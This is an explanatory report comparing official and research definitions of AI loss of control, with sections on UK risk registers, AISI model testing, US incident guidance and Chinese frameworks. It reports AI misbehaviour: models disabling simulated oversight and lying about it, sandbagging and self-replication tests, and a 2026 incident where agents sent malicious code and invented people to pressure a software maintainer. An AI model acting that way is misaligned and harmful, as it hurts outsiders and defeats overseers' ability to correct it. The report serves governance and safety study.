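# How Government Ministries Define Catastrophic AI Risk, and What Goes Wrong When the Definitions Differ

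## What loss of control means and what an official definition does

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener wrote about this fear in the early decades of computing, but governments took it up much later. In November 2023, the countries attending a summit at Bletchley Park in England signed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026. Science ministries, emergency planners, intelligence agencies, defence ministries and regulators have all since written about the risk, but they define it differently. Some use the term whenever people can no longer rely on a model to follow directions, while others reserve it for a catastrophe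 that may be irreversible.

### How it differs from misuse and malfunction

The usual classification of AI risks comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), part of a scientific review that governments launched at Bletchley. It sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is the easiest to recognise, because the system does what its user asks and the user is a fraudster or a hacker. In a malfunction, nobody wants the harm. Most malfunctions are mundane. For example, a model invents a fact, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) botches a long task, and someone notices and corrects it or turns it off. The report also classes loss of control as a malfunction, but treats it separately because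 people fail to notice and correct the problem.

They argue that three conditions must hold together for that to happen. The system must be capable of undermining control, for example by hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop it. It must tend to use those abilities in that way. And people must have deployed it with enough access and permissions to do damage, which makes an agent with a cloud computing account more worrying than a customer service chatbot.

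The tendency could come from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the skill but applied it to the wrong goal. A much more capable system with a wrong goal might resist correction, since correction would end its pursuit of that goal. There is some laboratory evidence of such behavior. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judged that current systems fell short of the abilities needed. Casper and Mindermann (2026) reached the same view that July in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*,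 but reported growing evidence for every component ability.

These categories overlap. A person might deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free. Bengio and colleagues count that as a route to loss of control, even though it starts as something close to misuse. Researchers also describe a passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter to the active kind, where systems undermine control, and discuss scenarios like the passive kind under human autonomy. Casper and Mindermann put both kinds under one heading. A ministry that borrows its definition from one group will therefore cover different risks than if it had borrowed from the other.

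### Four wordings side by side

Officials can borrow from at least four prominent wordings. Besides the two already mentioned, one is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Another is in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report on emergency planning that the British government commissioned from the research organisation RAND.

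| Source | Which systems | What fails | Whether people can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Systems "operate outside of anyone's control" | Only at extreme cost, or not at all |
| European Commission | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No condition |
| Casper and Mindermann | "Advanced AI systems" | Systems "come to operate outside of human control" | "No clear path" |
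| Somani and colleagues | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | Human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" the system | No condition |

None of the four definitions requires superhuman AI, but the level of capability they assume varies. The European drafters set their threshold outside the definition, by applying the chapter only to the most advanced models. Its chairs wrote it on the assumption that about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. The Singapore text has lowered its threshold. Its 2025 edition referred to advanced systems "such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can), and the 2026 edition drops those words. Casper and Mindermann give no reason for the change, but elsewhere in the document they describe agents already at large online that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own running, which doesn't require AGI.

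The difference between oversight and control sounds like hair-splitting until one tries it on a case. Oversight is watching a system and judging what it does; control includes the power to change what it does. Suppose an AI agent that nobody is watching wrecks a bank's records in an hour, and an engineer then pulls the plug without difficulty. Oversight failed to constrain the agent and the results were severe, so the RAND wording seems to fit. Under the wording of Bengio and colleagues it does not, because getting control back was cheap. (The case is hypothetical and the contrast is an inference from the two texts.)

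The definitions have changed most on recovery, with a new test in each edition of the international report. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) counted control as lost when society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) replaced this with the absence of a clear path to regaining control, the phrase that Singapore still uses. The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. If a government could stop a rogue system only by shutting down most of its own data centres, the 2025 wording left it unclear whether control had been lost, because the shutdown is a path to regaining it, and perhaps quite a clear one. The 2026 wording counts this case as a loss of control because recovery would be extremely costly.

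The definitions also differ over whose control counts. Bengio and colleagues require a system to be outside *anyone's* control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers cannot "reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the outcome. If thieves steal a model and it obeys them, the developer has lost control of it, but Bengio and colleagues' definition would count this only as misuse because the thieves can still steer the model.

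### Apollo's search for an agreed definition

The broadest attempt to find a common definition of loss of control did not find one. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (November 2025), begins by comparing the definitions already used in governance frameworks and research papers. These definitions differed on how intelligent the system must be, the distinction between oversight and control, and whether control can be regained. Some tied the risk to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell required only a "sufficiently capable machine".

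Stix and colleagues then looked at industries with longer experience of dangerous machinery and found even more confusion over the term. In cybersecurity, loss of control can mean unauthorised access to personal data. In the car industry, it means a vehicle rotating away from the driver's intended path. Aviation authorities use it for an aircraft that leaves its flight path, but also for a remote pilot who cannot command a drone. Nuclear regulators apply it to both a runaway chain reaction and a lost radioactive source. Defence documents have used it for an adversary seizing a nuclear weapon and for lost information. Stix and colleagues concluded that none of these meanings carries over well to AI, because other sectors have not had to account for a machine that might itself drive the loss of control.

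So the team turned from definitions to scenarios. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and found 40 scenarios that matched at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for the team to estimate the cost in dollars. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction; the rest included power cuts, pandemics, a war and a cyber incident. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The team acknowledged that money is a crude measure, but the spread gives a fair idea of how wide a range of outcomes the phrase "loss of control" covers. They proposed three degrees of loss of control in place of a single definition, and warned that without some shared vocabulary officials would both raise false alarms over small failures and miss the early signs of large ones.

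Their sharpest comparison was between the European wording and the 2025 international one. In their view, loss of control has arguably already happened under the European wording, because a coding system wiped a company's production database after receiving explicit instructions to change nothing, which clearly showed that its users could not reliably direct it. They argued that the same incident came nowhere near loss of control under the international wording, since the users easily regained control.

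That reading probably overstates the gap. The European chapter says to interpret its list of risks, in cases of doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm. It also requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, and one company's deleted database would hardly qualify. The chapter defines a risk that a developer must consider in advance, while the international report describes a scenario that has come about, and it is reasonable for a forward-looking definition to be broader. Some of the gap remains, though, because the European chapter lists irreversibility as a feature that can contribute to a systemic risk, not as an essential one. A severe but recoverable failure could therefore fall inside the European definition and outside the international one.

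In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think the problem is more basic, because people who write at length about losing control rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control is always relative to somebody and to some level of activity. A company can lose control of its model while the government keeps control of the situation, and a society can lose control of things it cares about, such as its food supply, without any AI system gaining control of anything. This helps in reading official texts, because ministries sit at different levels and each tends to write about its own.

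### What officials use a definition for

A loose definition makes a research paper a little less clear. Government officials, however, use definitions to settle practical matters, and four of these matters recur throughout the documents on AI.

An official definition determines what a government counts. A risk register, a government's list of serious risks, needs an entry threshold, and that threshold depends on how officials classify the event. Stix and colleagues cite the US Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, which counted a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event once direct losses passed $100 million, but set the threshold at $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. An attack that caused $500 million in direct losses would therefore be listed only if it were classified as an attack on physical infrastructure.

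Official definitions determine who is responsible for a risk. In British practice, each risk has a lead department that must plan for it and respond to it. Several bodies already have an interest in loss of control. According to the House of Lords Library, a risk unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology coordinates work on it with the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, said one would expect MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to be thinking about it as well. An official who regards an incident as a software failure will probably call different people from one who regards it as a hostile act.

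Official definitions determine what companies must report. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must report to the state. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025 defines the term much more broadly. Its list of behaviours includes an AI system acting against its instructions or beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Read literally, and without the reference to harming humanity at the end of the list, that would cover many ordinary faults. But under a narrow definition, regulators never hear about near misses they might learn from.

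Finally, an official definition helps determine which powers officials may use. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and their first recommendation was that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental loss of control, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. The measures recommended against an adversarial system go as far as cutting off electricity, and would need authorisation at the level of national security. These are proposals, not law, but under any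 such scheme the classification of an incident would largely determine the response.

### Why public bodies define the same risk differently

Political scientists would not expect ministries to agree. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis and a standard work on bureaucratic politics, describes government as a set of organisations with their own routines and priorities, run by officials whose views depend heavily on the posts they hold. Applied to AI, this suggests four sources of difference: mandate, powers, time horizon and the evidence each body trusts. A body that plans for emergencies looks for an event, while one that tests models looks for a behaviour. An adviser can work with a vague boundary, but an official who may fine a company or shut down a network needs one that will stand up in court. Some bodies deal with incidents that may need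 a response within hours, while others deal with trends that may take decades. Some trust laboratory results most, and others intelligence reporting or records of past disasters. This explanation is inferred from what the bodies do, since few authors explain their choice of words. Gruetzemacher is an exception. He concedes that there is no generally agreed definition, and says he took the 2026 international wording because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks, which are the cases his response plans cover.

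## Science ministries and AI institutes: behaviour to be measured in models

In February 2026 a British parliamentarian asked the science ministry how the government coordinates its preparedness for AI loss-of-control scenarios. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister there, replied in March with *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which described research but named no plan, exercise or chain of command. Narayan wrote that the AI Security Institute (AISI) studies the capabilities that could help AI evade human control and the "propensity of models to engage in misaligned actions". On this view, loss of control starts with what models can do and tend to do, which officials learn by testing them.

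### Capability and propensity

AISI separates capabilities from propensities because they need different tests. A capability is what a model can do when asked, so testers can measure it by requesting the behaviour directly. A propensity is what a model does unasked, so testers give it a different task and watch what it does. The two match the first two of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control. The third, how much access people give a system, depends on whoever deploys it.

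The fullest public results on capability are in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems and lists loss of control as a separate test domain. In that domain, it concentrates on self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. Success rates on the self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could sometimes sandbag when testers prompted them to, but AISI had no evidence of a model attempting either spontaneously.

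The 60% figure sounds more alarming than it should. RepliBench, UK AISI's benchmark for self-replication, splits the process into stages. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early stages (obtaining computing power and money) but struggled with the later ones (copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them). UK AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. But the report covers only models released up to October 2025, so it probably understates what current models can do.

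### The July 2026 incident and what followed

The most striking evidence on propensity came by accident, when UK AISI set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network in July 2026. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off, a combination that ordinary users do not get. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed odd data transfers on 28 July, stopped every run within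 about an hour, and found no resulting harm.

AISI accepted part of the blame. A faulty prompt had led some agents to treat the challenge as having no legitimate solution, and nobody had told them not to interfere with outsiders. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task legitimately. No agent tried to break out of its secure test environment.

Whether this was loss of control depends on which definition is used. It arguably meets the European Commission's definition, since the testers could not reliably direct the agent. It falls well short of the 2026 international definition, since they regained control with little effort. Both readings are inferences from the texts. AISI calls the behaviour "unsanctioned" in its post and does not use the term "loss of control".

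A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), began by replaying the attack with simulated tools. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. With 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently took actions they had said would hurt a real person.

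For an institute's tests, this means that questioning a model is a poor substitute for watching it work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* had similarly found, in a review of 19 earlier studies, that tests of deceptive behaviour gave stronger evidence than tests of what models know about themselves.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else. The table shows the results and the main reason each model gave in its written reasoning for not doing so.

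| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
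| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons. However, Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and the researchers would not say how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do to real targets, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

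Testers also cannot count on being able to read a model's reasoning for much longer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds outside research into remedies through its Alignment Project, a funding consortium for work on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total funding at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI also tests OpenAI's models, though the project's money goes to research grants. The grants are worth up to £1 million each, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Applications have closed, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

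Applicants had to address one of two questions set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them in the first place. The second question is about propensity, while the first is about containing systems that may have it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the purpose as reducing novel risks such as "unintended autonomous behaviour or potential loss of control".

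The UK government also has a commercial motive. When it launched the project, it argued that solving alignment would remove lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to AI adoption.

### The American centre

The nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and most of its work concerns other things. A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed five focus areas for the centre:

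- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The list does not include loss of control, and the centre's output largely fits the list. NIST has published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and joint work with AISI. The centre also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its newest draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In work on dangerous capabilities, uplift is mainly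 used to measure misuse.

In October 2026, though, the centre and two security agencies defined something very close to loss of control without using the phrase. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the measures meant to maintain human oversight. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term American agencies have been adopting since Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. A NASA explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), cites the order in a later update. The guidance applies the term to ordinary AI agents, whereas researchers usually reserve it for machines far more capable than people.

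The American drafters defined the boundaries of a control incident more carefully than most. If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agent's actions count as instructed, and the attack is not primarily a control incident. They also separated control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network unasked causes both, but one that makes unauthorised payments may cause only a control incident. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one.

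The definition does not require lasting damage or harm to an outsider, and it has no test of recovery. The British incident in July would easily meet it, although this is also an inference.

### What the new names changed

Both institutes opened in November 2023 with "safety" in their names, and both dropped the word in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute that February. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance regimes, describes the change as a narrowing from broad AI safety to national security. The trends report, published under the new name, still treats loss of control as a subject for testing, so Britain seems to have moved the topic under security without removing it.

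The American change went further. The original institute had a general brief to develop benchmarks for assessing risk and to promote good practice. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed and restructured it and said it would focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. That standard is awkward to apply to a danger that people hope to prevent before it ever occurs. After the summer of 2026 it was easier to argue that uncontrolled agents met the standard, which may be why the October guidance appeared when it did.

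By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. No statute defines its role, so another secretary could redirect it again. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for establishing the centre in law, partly to protect it from political influence. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do this.

### Why measure, and where measurement stops

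The best argument for treating loss of control as measurable behaviour is that officials can find out when they are wrong. Mythos 5 tried to deliver its attack in 60% of simulated runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Whatever explains the drop, a ministry with a single opinion about "advanced AI" would have missed it. Testing also lets officials study a problem while it is small. AISI first saw a model aim social engineering at real people in July. Within three months it had a replay of the event, a comparison of eight models and a plausible explanation, that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

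Some evidence suggests that such measurements can predict failures. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scored 13 leading models on warning behaviours, then placed them in contained scenarios where they could pursue misaligned aims and evade monitoring. Scores and failure rates correlated strongly (r = 0.84), so the scores accounted for about 70% of the variation in failure rates between models. This is impressive for a proof of concept, but the failures were also simulated, so the study shows only that behaviour in one artificial setting predicts behaviour in another.

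Researchers throughout the field have difficulty showing that laboratory results hold in the real world. None of the 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* had high external validity, meaning good grounds to expect the same result outside the experiment. The review judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence, not a probability. Its two studies of autonomous replication gave conflicting evidence. The review covered systems only up to mid-2025, and its doubts about whether models understand their own situation seem out of date now that several models can tell when they are being tested. A deeper and more lasting problem is that a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be one that no responsible researcher could run.

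These results are therefore of little help to an emergency planner who needs to estimate likelihood. Ten of the 122 runs were bad, or about 8%, but all 122 were attempts at one very hard task with the filters off. UK AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other settings, and its trends report carries a warning against reading it as a forecast. To estimate the probability of a national emergency from a test result, the planner would also need to know how many such agents are in use, what they can access, who is watching them and how quickly anyone could stop them.

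Test results also don't settle who should act. In July the responsibility was clearly AISI's, because it was running the agents itself. It shut them down, alerted GitHub, which hosted the software project, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It had resumed most testing by the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI has less power over a company's agents. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. If a developer refuses to let it test a model before release, nobody is obliged to tell Parliament or the public, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out. Responsibility is also unsettled in the United States. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises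 a meeting of more than 400 people in May, leaves the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users for future work.

The first publication from Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the science and industry department commissioned from the research organisation Gradient Institute, concerns AI agents that interact across organisations. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the study sorts risks by whether the agents share a single authority, come under a federation of several, or have no common governance, as on the open internet. It then identifies who could apply each control, and finds that for some risks nobody currently can.

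## Emergency planners: a sudden event to be planned for

Test results show how a model behaves, but an emergency planner needs an event with a beginning, an estimate of how bad it could get and a list of the people who would have to deal with it. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, is responsible for this work. Its COBR Directorate, named after the committee that ministers convene in a crisis, has handled long-term resilience and immediate response since 2025. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report from July, lists the year's emergencies, including three winter storms, a meningitis outbreak in Kent, a terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue and a heatwave that reached 37.3°C in Suffolk.

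Emergency planners would presumably take loss of control to mean an incident that starts suddenly, does harm on a national scale and needs an emergency response. This is an inference from the kinds of event they include in the national register.

### How the National Risk Register works

The British government's full list of serious dangers, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The government published the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They range from heavy snow to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

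All of these are acute risks, which the guide defines as discrete, time-bound events that require a sudden emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change, are continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. They can be just as serious, but officials assess them separately and leave them off the register.

The department responsible for an acute risk prepares a reasonable worst-case scenario for it, meaning the worst plausible version once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. These scenarios are deliberately worse than what officials expect. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses services such as electricity and telecommunications for several more. This method could cause a problem for AI, because a planner might well exclude as too extreme the kind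 of outcome that the 2026 international definition requires.

Planners next estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period, and place it in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. The top band starts at only 25% because everything on the register is fairly unlikely. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen falls in the 5% to 25% band.

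The set period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, because malicious threats change much more quickly. Planners use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the risk of floods and accidents. For attacks, they combine judgements about the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of the likely targets, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

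Impact also has five levels. Planners score a scenario on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international order. They then combine these into one overall score. The 2025 edition gives indicators for deaths and economic cost:

| Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
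| 2. Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3. Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4. Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step up the scale multiplies the deaths by about five and the cost by ten, up to a top level. The scale suits storms and train crashes, but it can't distinguish the worst AI scenarios from one another. Even the least expensive loss-of-control scenario that Stix and colleagues costed would reach the top level on cost alone. Human extinction and a very expensive cyber incident could therefore get the same economic score.

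The numbers matter less to planners than the work that comes with an entry. The lead department must ensure that response and recovery plans exist, and panels of outside experts, each with an independent chair, challenge the assessment. Exercises may also follow. The government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise and has announced its largest home defence exercise in decades for 2027. The 2027 exercise will test how ministers and officials cope with hybrid attacks on Britain. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) identifies it as Operation ALBISTON SHADOW but says the scenario will stay classified.

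### Where AI sits

British officials classed AI as a chronic risk in the 2023 register, as Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reported, and they still do. In the 2025 edition, they wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", but their two examples, more misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness, were slow-moving.

AI affects the acute register through other risks. At every update, the department responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI interact with it and make it worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled people. The July progress report also puts AI under "longer term challenges", and mentions jobs, social trust, cyber attacks and deepfakes.

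The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, discusses chronic risks in detail, covering 26 of them under seven themes. It assigns no likelihood bands or impact levels because the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science judged that such estimates work less well for lasting, systemic problems. They reviewed the evidence, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

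The AI chapter is four pages long and does not mention loss of control. It covers biased outputs, poisoned training data, privacy, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses, energy use and an arms race between states. Its closest reference is a warning in the opening definition that AI could outpace safety measures. It also lists AISI's testing among the remedies but does not say that the tests cover loss of control.

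A diagram at the end of the chapter links AI to seven other risks. Only two of them are acute: a cyber attack, and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both are cases of misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. The chapter does not link AI to any emergency caused by the AI system itself.

The 2026 register does not seem to fill the gap. Its announced additions include:

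- cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems
- disruption to data infrastructure
- digital resilience failure
- interference in the democratic process
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

None of these is about loss of control, and the 2025 edition had no entry for it either, so the public register almost certainly still has none. The classified assessment may have one. According to the guide, the government leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the register, and the *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists end-to-end encryption as a risk but withholds the chapter on it.

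The government also classes climate change as a chronic risk. It covers that slow trend in one document and the emergencies it makes more likely, floods, heatwaves and wildfires, under their own entries in another. It could treat AI the same way, with the general spread of the technology as the chronic risk and a loss-of-control incident as one of the acute events it might produce. The British categories allow this, although officials have so far done so only for misuse.

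AISI's hacking incident, two weeks after the register was published, resembled an acute risk in that it was a discrete event that people had to stop quickly. But it was far too small for the register, which covers events with a substantial national impact.

Uncertainty is a more obvious reason for leaving loss of control out. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, an AI system actively undermining control will become a significant risk, so a percentage over two or five years would be hard to defend. But planners accept wide uncertainty about other risks. Digital resilience failure, the entry inspired by the global IT outage of July 2024, spans three of the five likelihood bands, from 1% to more than 25%, and three of the five impact levels, from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register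 with Cyber Warnings*. Planners may have included it despite this range because the outage had already happened, so everyone knew what kind of event was being assessed.

### The Jarvis answer and the second register

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February 2026 but did not say yes or no. He wrote that all risks in the register were under review, and that AI appeared in the 2025 edition as a chronic risk and in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers the full range of AI risks to Britain and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

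The British government therefore has at least two registers that cover AI, and loss of control is in the science ministry's but apparently not in the public one. Jarvis did not say in his answer how many scenarios the ministry has, how likely officials think they are, or whether any of them has a response plan. Narayan answered Mohamed's companion question about coordination eight days later and did not mention the AI risk register.

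The two lists serve different purposes, which is a reasonable explanation for keeping both. The science ministry needs a register of everything AI might do, including harms that the emergency services and the army could not help with. The national register is for people such as local emergency planners and power station operators, and the 2025 edition says that officials left out chronic risks to make it more usable for them. For example, a hospital manager can prepare for a power cut but can do very little about a misaligned model.

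Yet a technical risk that belongs to the science ministry can still have its own entry in the national register, as severe space weather has had for years. Eruptions on the sun can damage satellites and power grids, few people outside the field understand them, and the science ministry now coordinates the government's work on the risk, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). If loss of control remains only in the science ministry's register, that ministry's greater expertise is not the only reason.

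The chronic label also fits poorly with what the science ministry says about speed. In another answer in March, Narayan wrote that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress" in AI, with transformative effects on national security. If progress is that fast, an annual or occasional review of slow trends might miss it. Since 2025, however, the Cabinet Office has been able to reassess risks and add new ones to the classified assessment as the evidence changes.

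The Cabinet Office's emergency planners may already be moving closer to the model testers at AISI. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The announcement promised a "suite of measures" to protect the country from increasingly powerful AI.

### China and the United States

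The version of China's national emergency plan released in February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" as an area for mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The researchers interpret the plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. This is plausible, but the phrase is ambiguous because *anquan*, the Chinese word for security, also means safety. It could cover anything from a hacked chatbot to a system that nobody can stop.

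Loss of control also appears by name in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team published in 2024. Their 2025 update made preventing loss of control a governance principle. The framework is non-binding guidance. The same committee has issued emergency guidelines for companies that run generative AI services. These sort security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and give instructions for prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

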